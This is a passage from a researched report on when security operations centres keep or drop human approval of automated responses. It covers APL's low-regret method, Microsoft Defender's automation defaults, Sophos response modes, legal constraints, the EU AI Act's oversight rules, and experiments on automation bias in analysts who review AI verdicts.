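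All of this assumes that the approver is always right. Suppose instead that the approver wrongly approves a share a of the false alerts and wrongly rejects a share r of the real ones, and that each rejected attack causes a further loss M. The threshold becomes

p > (1 − a)C / ((1 − a)C + L + rM)

If the approver in the server example approves 20% of false alerts and rejects 10% of real ones, and each wrong rejection costs another $500,000, the threshold falls from 91% to 70%. Both kinds of error weaken the case for the gate. If the approver agrees to everything, the threshold is zero, because the gate delays the response without preventing any mistakes.

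### Actions that do little harm even when the alert is wrong

Estimating p is often hard before an attack is over. APL, the laboratory that ran the financial-sector pilot, developed a method that mostly avoids the problem by looking for what it calls low-regret actions, which have a C close to zero. The threshold for these actions is also close to zero, so they are worth taking even if the alert is probably false.

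Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) sorts responses into a matrix:

| Benefit | Regret | Examples | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Removing malware; locking an account after repeated failed logins | Already common practice, mostly through vendors' products |
| Low | Low | Blocking a suspect address that nobody in the organization has ever tried to reach; removing adware | The best place to add automation |
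| High | High | Responding when attackers compromise a website that the business depends on; installing software patches | Keep human oversight, and rely more on prevention |
| Low | High | Disruptive responses to unconfirmed threats | Investigate first, and do not automate |

Benefit in this matrix depends largely on whether anyone has confirmed the threat, so it combines p with L. Regret is close to C, but the 2018 paper uses the word loosely, counting malware removal as low-regret partly because experts recommend it for confirmed threats. APL's later papers define a low-regret action more strictly, as one that is extremely unlikely to disrupt operations even if the threat assessment is wrong. Blocking an address that nobody uses meets this stricter definition, but antivirus quarantine doesn't, since a 2010 McAfee update disabled thousands of computers by quarantining a harmless Windows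 file.

The same action can be low-regret in one case and high-regret in another. Blocking an address does no harm if nobody has ever contacted it, but may stop work if the address belongs to a cloud provider that also hosts one of the company's own tools. *Low-Regret Response Actions* (Watson and Hancock, 2018) therefore tells organizations to ask when to automate an action instead of which actions to automate. It suggests starting with decisions that the most experienced analysts consider routine, and working out the conditions under which those analysts would always agree. For disruptive responses to unconfirmed threats, a team can regularly ask its analysts which missing fact would have shown that the action was safe, then check whether a company system already records it.

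### The argument from antivirus software

Watson and Hancock tell organizations that distrust automation, "You allow automated response actions everyday". By 2018, antivirus programs had been removing files without approval for nearly two decades. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory points out that many organizations let a vendor remove files this way without seeing the vendor's data or reasoning, yet require a person to approve the same action when it comes from their own playbook.

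The comparison shows that these organizations don't object to automatic action in principle. They may have good reason to trust a vendor's rule more than their own, because the vendor can test it on far more cases. To be 95% confident that a rule is right at least 99% of the time, a team needs to see about 300 alerts in a row without a false one. A vendor with millions of customers might collect those in a day, while a company where the rule raises one alert a week would need almost six years.

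A SOC can estimate how much harm a mistake would do better than a vendor can, because it can search the company's logs to see whether the company needs a particular address, which a vendor usually cannot know. APL similarly notes that vendors rarely take low-benefit, low-regret actions by default, because those depend on local policy and conditions. A SOC without the data to prove that an address is malicious may still have enough to show that blocking it would interrupt nobody.

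### How the scoring works

APL applied the method to indicators of compromise at two points: at the center that shares them and at the organization that receives them. Frick (2021), in *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Cyber Threat Intelligence Triage*, describes the sharing center's part:

1. Software extracts indicators that arrive with some sign of malicious use, such as a match with a detection rule.
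2. It removes known false positives and anything on an allow list, such as search engines, popular name servers and services that the center's members depend on.
3. It checks the remaining indicators for traits that malicious ones often have and important resources rarely do.
4. It labels those that pass as low-regret, attaches the reasons and sends them to members in a format that their software can read.

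The traits in step 3 are mostly easy to look up. A newly registered domain is unlikely to be essential to anyone yet, and APL's pilot workflow accepted any suspicious domain less than 30 days old. An internet address that has hosted only one or two domains is less likely to carry an important website than one that has hosted hundreds. For files, the software checks for traits that analysis tools associate with malware. An indicator can also pass if a trusted analyst has judged it malicious.

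Frick argues against waiting for proof that an indicator is malicious, because attackers have often stopped using it by then. APL's software rechecked or re-sent indicators that were still turning up after seven days, since many organizations remove their blocks after a week to a month. A separate workflow withdrew scores that turned out to be wrong.

The receiving organization then makes its own checks. *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Response to Indicators* (Frick, 2021) recommends that software discard false positives, skip anything the organization's tools already block, and send anything on its allow list to an analyst. The software then searches the organization's records for any user or program that has contacted the address or used the file. If it finds none, it blocks the indicator automatically. If it finds any, it checks the indicator against reputation services and searches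 the logs further, and an analyst reviews the indicators that remain unclear.

The playbook in the financial-sector pilot looked up an address's reputation before it searched the logs. Searching the logs first avoids many reputation lookups, which can use a lot of bandwidth and exceed license limits. It also changes the purpose of the check, because the software first checks whether a block would hurt anyone, and then checks whether the address is dangerous only if necessary.

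According to Frick, APL's pilots found that "up to 99%" of incoming indicators that were not false positives met this threshold, meaning nothing in the organization had ever used them. At 99%, people would have to consider only 100 of every 10,000 genuine indicators. On the sharing side, where the software could not search each member's logs, APL's checks rated only about a third of incoming intelligence as low-regret.

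The 99% is a best case, and Frick gives no average or range. It also counts indicators regardless of urgency, which overstates how much of the security problem the automation solved. An address that no computer has contacted is only a possible future threat. The remaining 1% can include the most urgent cases, such as an address that a computer contacted this morning, which may mean that an attacker is already inside. The figure covers only blocking, and blocking an unused address is much less disruptive than isolating a computer or disabling an account.

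Past use does not always predict future need. A company might block a new domain on Monday and sign a contract with its owner on Friday. Frick therefore recommends making each block easy to undo and keeping records so that analysts can regularly review the automatic decisions. Analysts then supervise the automation ("on the loop") instead of approving each action ("in the loop"). Frick reports that the pilot organizations found it more efficient to review the automation's performance and fix its mistakes than to review every indicator beforehand.

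### The state-government pilot

APL tested the method in 2019 and 2020 with Arizona, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Texas and Maricopa County. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns state and local governments about attacks, also took part. CISA paid for the one-year trial, which ran on working government networks.

CISA's *Enabling Rapid Cyber Response* reports that the average time from first identifying an indicator to blocking it fell from three days to about three minutes. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial* reports that one state was warned early enough to block 270,000 attacks from a single source on the day it first appeared, and half a million over several days. These were probably connection attempts, since one scanning program can make thousands an hour, and few would have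 led to a break-in even without the block.

The three days included the time it took to identify, share and receive an indicator, so removing approval gates accounts for only part of the improvement. The financial-sector pilot gives a rough idea of how much. It also automated sharing, but its tickets still waited for people, and its average response took about three hours. Faster sharing could plausibly have cut the states' time from days to hours, and automatic blocking could have cut it from hours to minutes.

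Neither CISA nor APL reports how many of the states' automatic blocks were mistakes, although that count would be the best test of the method. CISA says a block from the feed is nearly certain not to disrupt operations. MS-ISAC later offered the feed to members across the country, and CISA published 85 of the workflows for other organizations to adapt. CISA acknowledges in its guide that not every state or local government would be able to adopt SOAR immediately.

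### Microsoft makes full automation the default

APL had asked organizations to remove their own approval gates for one kind of action. Microsoft removed a gate for many customers at once by changing a default setting.

When Defender for Endpoint raises an alert, it starts an automated investigation on the affected computer. It examines files, running processes and other items related to the alert and rates each as malicious, suspicious or clean. For every malicious item, it prepares a remediation action, such as quarantining a file. The customer's automation level then determines whether the action happens immediately.

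Microsoft's default automation level originally required approval for any remediation. New customers got full automation by default from August 16, 2020, according to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*. On February 16, 2021, Microsoft began switching existing customers who had signed up for preview features to full automation. Customers could change the setting back, and the switch did not override levels they had already chosen for particular device groups.

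israelcohen (2021), in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, a post on the company's blog, explains that Microsoft had improved the accuracy of its malware detection, added an undo function and strengthened the system that runs the investigations. Microsoft had also seen thousands of cases in which fully automated customers contained a threat while customers with the old default remained at high risk because their actions were waiting for approval. These reasons fit the formula well. Better accuracy raises p, an undo function lowers C, and long waits mean that L is large.

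The post also reports that organizations with full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than those with lower levels of automation. This doesn't establish that full automation caused the difference, because many of the customers had chosen their own level. A company that turned off approval before Microsoft made this the default may have had a more active security team, more computers or more malware, any of which could increase the number of samples removed. The figure also doesn't count harmless files removed by mistake, which are the main risk of removing the approval gate.

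Some of the difference probably comes from the gate. Defender treats an unanswered request as rejected after seven days, so the malware stays in place. If both groups had encountered the same amount of malware, the 40% would mean that gated customers removed about 71 samples for every 100 that fully automated customers removed. A fairer test would compare customers who joined shortly before August 16, 2020 with those who joined shortly after, because the date determined their default and they had little other reason to differ.

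Customers can also keep a gate for only some files. One setting requires approval only for files in core folders, which hold the operating system. Another lets the software act without approval only in temporary folders, where downloads and installers often leave files that nobody needs for long. These settings use a file's location as a rough estimate of C. The core-folder setting would prevent a mistake like McAfee's only if the approver recognized the file.

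### From removing files to isolating people and machines

Quarantining a file usually affects one program, but Microsoft's automatic attack disruption takes larger steps without approval, such as disabling a user's account. Microsoft has extended attack disruption to customers who have only Defender for Endpoint.

Attack disruption acts on a whole incident. Defender combines signals from email, accounts, computers and cloud applications, identifies which assets the attacker controls and contains them. An unusual login is much less likely to be innocent when the same account has just opened a phishing email and started to encrypt files on several computers.

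Microsoft says that its detectors for containment actions maintain a precision of at least 99%, based on data from real use. It runs each new detector in audit mode first and then releases it gradually, and its experts keep reviewing the results.

At 99% precision, acting at once is better under the formula unless a wrong action would do more than 99 times as much harm as the delay. Mistakes still add up across many customers. Microsoft's *defender news* reports that Defender disrupts about 68,000 attacks a month with over 99% confidence. If the precision were exactly 99%, about 680 of those disruptions would be mistakes.

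The precision may also vary between customers. According to trackr.live's independent analysis, *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), the false-positive rate depends on the normal activity on a customer's network, which Microsoft cannot control. A company whose administrators often run scripts across hundreds of computers could see more mistakes than average. As of May 2026, trackr.live reported, Microsoft had not published overall false-positive rates for attack disruption in use.

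Microsoft says attack disruption can take these actions without manual approval even on devices set to "Semi", the family of settings that requires approval for some or all file remediation. Defender could therefore cut a laptop off from the network without approval but need an analyst's approval to deal with a suspicious file on it. This makes sense if Defender has much stronger evidence of an attack in progress than it has about the file, but a customer who chose "Semi" to keep control over disruptive actions may not expect it.

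Administrators have to exclude any assets they don't want attack disruption to act on. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes separate exclusion lists for user accounts, device groups and IP addresses. Excluding a device group also turns off automated investigations for that group. Customers who want to opt out completely have to open a support case and briefly explain why. Microsoft discourages both excluding assets and opting out, and most customers will probably keep the default because of the extra effort.

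The security team can undo any of the automatic actions, although Microsoft warns that releasing an account or computer too early could let the attacker resume. Undoing an action also works only if the team understands what happened. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes a 2025 incident in which an employee entered a password on a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not realize Defender had done this, so they thought the attacker was spreading through the network and called in the organization's security leaders. The automatic response was correct but still caused an emergency, which the formula does not account for.

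*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a SANS Institute research paper, argues that automatic containment needs limits on how far it can reach and which privileged accounts it can affect, because high confidence is not a sufficient safeguard.

### Full isolation for laptops, partial blocking for servers

In May 2026 Microsoft released a preview that lets attack disruption isolate a compromised computer completely. Before this, it could make other protected computers block contact with the machine, which did little for a laptop in a café with no protected computers nearby. The new action cuts the compromised computer's own connections. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that the isolation ends automatically after a set time, so a mistake cannot keep someone offline indefinitely.

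Microsoft describes how Defender automatically isolated a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. An employee had opened a malicious file that used a legitimate Windows program to download more code. Defender triggered the isolation 102 seconds after the first serious alerts and completed it at 128 seconds. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity on the computer and no sign that the attack had spread. To act as quickly, an analyst would have had to read the alerts, judge them and approve the isolation in about two minutes. Microsoft chose the example to promote the feature, so it shows what the software can do but not how it usually performs.

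Other vendors let customers decide whether to require approval. Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes a playbook that isolates computers with serious infections. An administrator can set it to act automatically or wait for approval.

Microsoft limits automatic isolation to end-user workstations, even though the overall precision of 99% is well above the 91% threshold for the hypothetical server. Precision may be lower on servers, where administrators' legitimate work often looks like an attack. Mistakenly isolating some servers, such as domain controllers, would also cost far more than $200,000.

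Microsoft has instead made the automatic action on important servers milder. As trackr.live explains, Defender blocks particular kinds of traffic to and from a compromised domain controller, or another server that provides a basic network service, and leaves its essential functions running. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* also reports that critical systems keep running during containment. A partial block lowers C, possibly by a lot, but it can also lower the benefit if the attacker finds a route that is still open. It also requires critical machines to be labeled correctly, so trackr.live advises customers to check those labels first. This brings back the inventory problem that many SOCs never solved.

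Microsoft's vulnerability shielding, announced on November 17, 2026, in *Ignite 2026* (2026), loses its approval gate during an attack. It temporarily restricts access to computers with a known, unpatched software flaw. Before an attack, an AI agent proposes the restrictions, simulates them against 90 days of the company's past activity and waits for approval. Once Defender detects an attack in progress, it applies restrictions to exposed computers without waiting for approval. Microsoft says that customers can reverse a restriction with one click, and that it ends automatically once the patch is installed.

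Wrongly restricting a computer is about as harmful before an attack as during one. But waiting a day for approval before an attack will usually do no harm, while waiting a few minutes during one may let the attacker in. The restriction is also more likely to be necessary during an attack. An organization that writes its own playbooks could follow the same rule and require approval for a disruptive action only when there is no strong evidence of an active attack.

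### The gates that remained in 2026

The table mostly shows what products do by default or allow, and it relies heavily on Microsoft's documentation, which describes the company's defaults in detail. Individual customers may be more cautious. The evidence for email is the weakest, because an organization can automate most of its phishing response and still ask a person before deleting a message.

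Automatic response can affect industrial equipment even when that equipment cannot run Defender. Many controllers cannot run it, so Defender cannot isolate them directly. But it can make the protected computers around a suspicious device stop communicating with it. If one of those computers shows operators the state of a machine, they could lose that view without anyone having approved the action.

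| Action | Approval gate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Remove malicious email | Often gone | Mohsin and colleagues place it at the level where software acts and analysts supervise; in the SANS Institute's 2024 automation survey, 52% had automated their phishing response |
| Quarantine a file | Gone by default for newer Defender customers; they can restore it for all files or only some folders | Microsoft |
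| Block an address | Gone in APL's method if nobody in the organization has used the address; kept for unclear cases | Frick |
| Isolate a laptop | Gone in Defender's preview when confidence is high; optional in Check Point's playbook | Microsoft; Check Point |
| Disable an account | Gone when attack disruption acts; otherwise an authorized analyst has to start the action | Microsoft |
| Shut down or fully isolate a server | Kept for full isolation; gone for partial blocking of critical servers. Microsoft's examples of automatic actions do not include a shutdown | trackr.live; Microsoft |
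| Cut off industrial equipment | Kept for isolating equipment that cannot run Defender; gone when protected computers refuse contact with it | trackr.live |

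## Who has the authority to approve a disruptive action

A SOC can be certain that an attacker controls a server and still lack permission to disconnect it. The security team watches the organization's systems, but other departments usually run and depend on them. So some approval gates exist to obtain permission, even when nobody doubts the alert.

Incident responders described this arrangement in *Do You Play It by the Books?* (Schlette, Empl and colleagues, 2024), a study that combines nine interviews, an online survey of 147 practitioners and an analysis of 1,221 playbooks. One interviewee said, "Business units or third parties operate our infrastructure. We advise and coordinate measures." Another interviewee's team had to involve the company's email team whenever an attacker took over an account. Most of the interviewees worked for multinationals with more than 5,000 employees, where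 control over systems is probably more divided than in a small company.

### Who can give permission

Suppose an attacker has taken over a manufacturer's payroll server the night before payday. The analyst on duty can isolate the server with one command but might not have the authority to do so.

The head of payroll is the system owner, the person responsible for the work the server supports. The owner knows whether the payment run can wait a day but may know little about the attack. The owner also has a reason to refuse, because unpaid employees will complain to payroll, while other people will have to deal with a theft of data from the rest of the company.

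IT operations knows what else depends on the server and will have to restore it afterward. An executive responsible for both payroll and security can weigh a loss in one against a loss in the other, but is hard to reach at night and probably knows the least about the server. If an outside company hosts the server, the SOC may need that company's help too. One interviewee's team notified providers such as Amazon and Microsoft by email, outside its incident-tracking system.

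If the analyst has to ask these people one after another, each request adds a delay. Organizations can avoid this by deciding beforehand. One interviewee told Schlette and colleagues that the legal department approves playbooks and actions in advance. Another considered such permissions important but added, "At times you have to act without [explicit] permission." Organizations often handle attacks on business-critical systems outside the normal process. One company had a crisis mode with a dedicated team, and standing contracts with forensic firms.

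### What shared playbooks leave out

The 1,221 playbooks came from 14 sources, mostly SOAR vendors, which publish them for other organizations to adapt. Schlette and colleagues found that, on average, people carry out 3% of a playbook's steps and software carries out the rest. An average playbook has about 14 steps, so there are roughly four human steps for every ten playbooks.

These numbers don't mean that organizations have given up approval, because only 5.5% of the steps were countermeasures, such as blocking an address or resetting a password. The others looked up information, sorted and formatted data, sent messages or directed the workflow, and few people would want to approve those. Vendors also have a commercial reason to publish highly automated playbooks.

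A shared playbook can't specify who must approve a disruptive action at a particular company. In the survey, 40% of respondents used playbooks from outside, and all of those respondents had modified them. Some probably added approval gates when they did, although the study did not count gates in the modified versions.

Many organizations' playbooks are written instructions rather than software. About 77% of respondents had text-based playbooks and 39% had code-based ones, and more used playbooks for documentation (80%) than for automation (53%). An instruction such as "ask the email team to disable the account" is both an approval step and a manual response.

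When respondents chose the factors that influence incident response, 79% named technology, 69% internal directives, 66% people and 52% laws and regulations. The question was about incident response in general, so the answers don't show how often any of these factors leads to an approval requirement.

### How a provider gets permission in advance

The problem is sharpest for managed detection and response (MDR), a service in which an outside company's analysts watch a customer's systems and respond to attacks. These analysts own none of the systems they might shut down. The British security company Sophos has handled this by letting customers choose a response mode before anything happens:

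| Mode | What Sophos does | When a disruptive action can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | Reports the incident and helps the customer prioritize it | When the customer takes it |
| Collaborate | Investigates and works with the customer's contacts | After the customer consents or gets involved |
| Authorize | Contains the attack, then reports what it did | As soon as Sophos's analysts decide |

A customer in Collaborate mode can also tick a box that lets Sophos analysts proceed without approval, as they would in Authorize mode, if they try to phone every listed contact and nobody acknowledges. By contrast, Microsoft Defender does not remove a file if nobody answers the request to remove it.

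Under the fallback, Sophos could act after 15 minutes if it spent five minutes on each of three contacts. That is about half of the 29-minute average breakout time that CrowdStrike measured. A customer with a long contact list might do better to shorten it than to change modes.

Authorize mode allows exceptions too. Sophos tells customers who don't want its staff on sensitive devices to put those devices in a separate group and turn off Live Response, which gives its analysts remote access. This appears to block remote access but not isolation, so a hospital that wanted to protect its medication server from both would have to check what the analysts could still do to it.

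The choice of mode determines who may act, but not who is liable for a mistake. A customer who chose Authorize has agreed that Sophos can isolate machines without asking, yet could still argue that Sophos carelessly isolated the wrong one. The outcome would depend on the contract's liability terms and governing law. A customer who approved the same isolation in Collaborate mode would find that argument harder to make, so a cautious provider has a reason to ask even when it is confident.

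### What insurers and lawyers add

After a serious breach, people from outside the company may join the decision. For *Lessons Lost* (2023), Woods, Böhme and colleagues interviewed 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 incident responders and 16 people from the insurance industry, mostly about practice in the United States. A company with cyber insurance typically calls the insurer's hotline, which a law firm often operates. The law firm recommends responders from the insurer's approved list, and in many cases a lawyer hires them on the victim's behalf to keep their findings confidential if someone sues. US courts protect some work done to support legal advice.

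Changing contracts during an incident can delay the technical work. If a security company was already monitoring the victim, the lawyers usually ended that contract and drew up a new one for the investigation, though a minority preferred to hire a different company. If the old contract gave the provider permission to isolate machines, the new one has to renew that permission in the middle of an attack. One responder objected to spending time on negotiations during an incident. However, insurers agree prices and terms with their approved companies beforehand, and a participant in the researchers' workshop considered this a huge benefit to victims who would otherwise have to negotiate from scratch.

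Lawyers seem to have approved few individual response actions. All but one of the lawyers interviewed kept control of the investigation through regular meetings. They joined discussions of strategy but mostly stayed out of data collection and remediation. Most accepted that routing communication through them made the response somewhat less efficient. Woods and colleagues did not measure how long containment took, so the size of the delay is unknown.

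The lawyers had a clearer effect on what people wrote down. Many discouraged formal reports, and one responder estimated that lawyers asked for one in less than 5% of cases. A lawyer explained that if an outside expert recommends a measure in writing and the company does not adopt it, plaintiffs can call the company negligent.

An approval gate can create the same kind of evidence. Its log may show that an analyst asked at 1:10 to isolate a server and gave strong evidence, and that a manager refused or never answered. A company that fears a lawsuit could therefore want a named person to approve a disruptive action, but also worry about a record of what that person knew.

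Lawyers have less influence in some other countries. Woods told The Stack that the approach is much less common in the UK, where lawsuits over breaches matter less. Schlette and colleagues interviewed mostly German companies, which treated technical response and legal work as separate processes. At one company, the legal department received its own ticket when an incident involved personal data.

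### Whether the law requires a person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets a general duty of human oversight, but only for AI systems that the act classifies as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context.

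A human on the loop could meet all of these requirements. Article 14 requires confirmation before an action for only one type of high-risk system, those that remotely identify people by their faces or other physical traits. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

The article did not yet apply in late 2026. It was originally due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is August 2, 2028. The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure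 Spotlight* states that an Annex III system already in use before the 2027 date is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly or a public authority uses it, and that public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply.

Most security software will probably never fall under Article 14. AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a "safety component", and lawmakers explain in *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, published on ai-act-law.eu, that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as one. McCann FitzGerald points out that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 also require the operator to be an organization that its government has designated as critical. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a designated water company and unregulated at a smaller, undesignated one.

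Software that takes response actions is a harder case than software that raises alerts. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples based on the draft guidelines, excludes an AI system that monitors an energy grid's networks for attacks. But that system only alerts security staff and operates independently of the systems that control the grid, whereas a response agent could isolate a control-room computer. Under the amended definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a safety component can be something whose failure endangers people or property, and wrongly cutting operators off from a power station might count as such a failure. The recital's exemption for cybersecurity software does not exclude software that acts, so such an agent may still be exempt, but a recital only guides the interpretation of a law and is not binding like an article.

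The case for exempting security software is weaker when it is built into a regulated product. The Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) reports that the Commission's guidance on such products names cybersecurity AI as potentially high-risk. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes an official document under which AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices are expected to count as high-risk. If a component is high-risk, its maker would have to let people oversee and stop it, but Article 14 would not require anyone to approve each block.

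Other rules cover the organizations and people that respond to incidents. *Implementing Guidance* (2024), a draft from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, concerns a regulation that sets risk-management requirements for managed security providers, among others. One company in the study by Schlette and colleagues allowed only responders in the United States to work on incidents that affected US military contracts. A rule like this can force a SOC to wait for an eligible responder even when another analyst is available and has the same evidence.

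Security teams used approval gates for years before the AI Act existed, and the act's oversight duties for high-risk systems have not yet started to apply, so the act cannot be the reason teams adopted those gates.

### Answerable people and accurate alerts

Some people defend approval gates because they believe someone must be answerable for a disruptive action. The best support for this argument is Sophos's Collaborate mode. Sophos analysts have already investigated the alert when they ask the customer for consent, so distrust of software can't be the only reason for the wait. Martin's recollection that customers wanted an approval step even in playbooks that worked also supports the argument.

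Someone can be answerable for a response without approving each action. A manager who chooses Authorize mode is responsible for that choice, and a legal department that approves a playbook in advance is responsible for that approval. The need for an answerable person explains why somebody has to authorize a response, but not why they have to do it during the attack.

Concern about accuracy better explains some of the remaining gates. *Enabling Automation in Security Operations* (Watson, 2021) offers advice from the laboratory that ran the financial and state-government pilots. It separates responses that an organization has approved for full automation from responses that it has authorized but that still wait for an analyst. The second group includes quarantining a compromised device and resetting an administrator's password. The ticket can even contain the code to carry out the action. Since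 the organization has already authorized the response, the analyst's main job is to judge whether it fits the case.

Watson adds that the source of the information often determines whether a response needs approval. Software might automatically block a file flagged by a reliable source but ask an analyst about one flagged by a weaker source. The computers have the same owner in both cases, so the difference must come from the evidence. Microsoft's switch to full automation by default fits this explanation, because it followed better malware detection and not a change in who owned the computers. The new undo function may have mattered too. Watson's account is advice based on experience, not a count of how many approval requirements exist for each reason.

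The two explanations are hard to separate because the systems a SOC does not own are often the most expensive to shut down. A production server may have an approval gate because it belongs to another department or because a mistake would stop the factory. A fair comparison would need machines with different owners that are equally expensive to isolate and have equally precise alerts. If the SOC's own test servers had fewer gates than another department's, the need for permission would be the likely reason.

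A SOC could also record why approvers reject requests. If the head of payroll answers, "That's our backup job", the request was based on a factual mistake that a detector with access to the backup schedule might have avoided. If the answer is "Wait until we've paid everyone", the attack is real and the head of payroll has decided to accept the risk. A more accurate detector would not change that answer. The SOC would need the head of payroll to agree beforehand that it can isolate the server even on the night before payday.

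## How well people perform as approvers

The head of payroll may have the authority to refuse an isolation and still approve a mistaken one. The formula for when to act without waiting for approval includes the share of false alerts that approvers accept (*a*) and the share of real alerts that they reject (*r*). Recent experiments give rough values for both.

### What a reviewer needs to catch an error

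Suppose that at 2 a.m. a response tool prompts an analyst to approve isolating a server that is sending large files to an outside address. The server is running its weekly backup. To catch the mistake, the analyst needs enough time to look beyond the request and evidence from outside the tool, such as the backup schedule, because the tool's summary will repeat its mistake. An analyst who doesn't know the server may never think of a backup. The analyst also has to be free to refuse. If managers blame analysts for every missed attack but never for a needless isolation, approving is safer for them.

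Extra effort can discourage people from correcting an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. People with a more favorable view of AI also corrected fewer mistakes. An approval screen that takes one click to approve an action but requires a written explanation to reject it could have the same effect.

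### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two resulting kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they do nothing because the automation raised no alarm, and errors of commission when they act on its bad advice. An approval gate should prevent errors of commission, such as an analyst isolating a healthy server because a tool recommended it.

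People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. In a SOC, an approver makes the same mistake by refusing to isolate a server that an attacker controls.

More accurate tools can make people worse at catching the remaining errors. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Microsoft says its containment detectors have a precision of 99%. At that rate, an approver would see about 99 correct requests for every wrong one and have little reason to check the next one closely.

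Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) reviewed 48 articles about automation in SOCs for *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*. They recommend that a tool show analysts its past reliability, its confidence in the current recommendation, its reasons and the options it rejected. They drew these design requirements from the literature and did not measure whether they improve performance. In a companion review, *Humans and Automation* (2024), they write that analysts have reported missing, ignoring and failing to act on critical alerts.

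Analysts may not want the job of approver either. Tilbury and Flowerday surveyed 720 of them for *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (2025) and found that they preferred to handle a task entirely themselves or automate it fully. They had little desire for anything in between, which would include approving automated actions.

### A trial with 167 security analysts

The best evidence on how security analysts treat a machine's advice comes from a trial at Microsoft, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In the trial, 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 emails into malicious and harmless ones. One randomly chosen group worked without AI. Another saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's phishing agent. A third got the emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing that AI was involved.

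The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some by reversing verdicts and attaching plausible but false explanations. Each analyst's queue contained one harmless email labeled malicious and one malicious email labeled harmless. The analysts who saw the verdicts also learned how often such verdicts were right, and everyone earned more for working quickly and accurately.

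| Agent's verdict | Analysts who agreed after seeing it | Analysts who reached the same conclusion without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

The last row shows strong automation bias. Analysts missed a malicious email almost three times as often when the agent had called it harmless.

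For "malicious" verdicts, which are more like a request to act, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp them. But each analyst judged only one harmless email with a wrong "malicious" verdict, so the data are consistent with anything from about 15 percentage points less agreement to 27 points more. The analysts also did badly on these emails without any advice. When shown the wrong verdicts, they agreed with 54% of them, and an approval step fails in the same way whether the approver trusts the tool too much or makes the same mistake independently.

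These results suggest an *a* of 0.54 and an *r* of 0.12. With those values, the threshold for isolating the hypothetical production server without waiting would fall from 91% to about 53%. The true threshold is likely to be higher, because isolating a server is a more serious decision than sorting an email and an approver would probably take more care over it.

Bono argues that analysts should not review emails the agent judges harmless, and Microsoft's product already closes those emails automatically. In the trial, reviewers caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had called harmless, but they also labeled 14% of the truly harmless ones malicious. If the agent calls 20 emails harmless and is right about 19, a reviewer has about a 54% chance of catching the malicious one and will raise 2.7 false alarms on average. The trial gave four points for recognizing a malicious email and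 one for recognizing a harmless one, so reviewing these 20 emails would gain an average of 2.2 points and lose 2.7, not counting the analyst's time.

### Why experts may do better

Many experiments on automation bias use participants with nothing to gain or lose from the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports nine findings of automation bias and four studies that found none. Several of the studies that found it paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent.

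Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, possibly because of their training, though the comparison cannot prove that.

Experts also abandon correct answers after seeing wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumor cells, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 AI-supported assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting an error in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. Wrong switches were no more common under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. The 38 wrong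 switches are about 7% of all assessments, including those with good advice, so the figure is not comparable with the 54% in Bono's trial.

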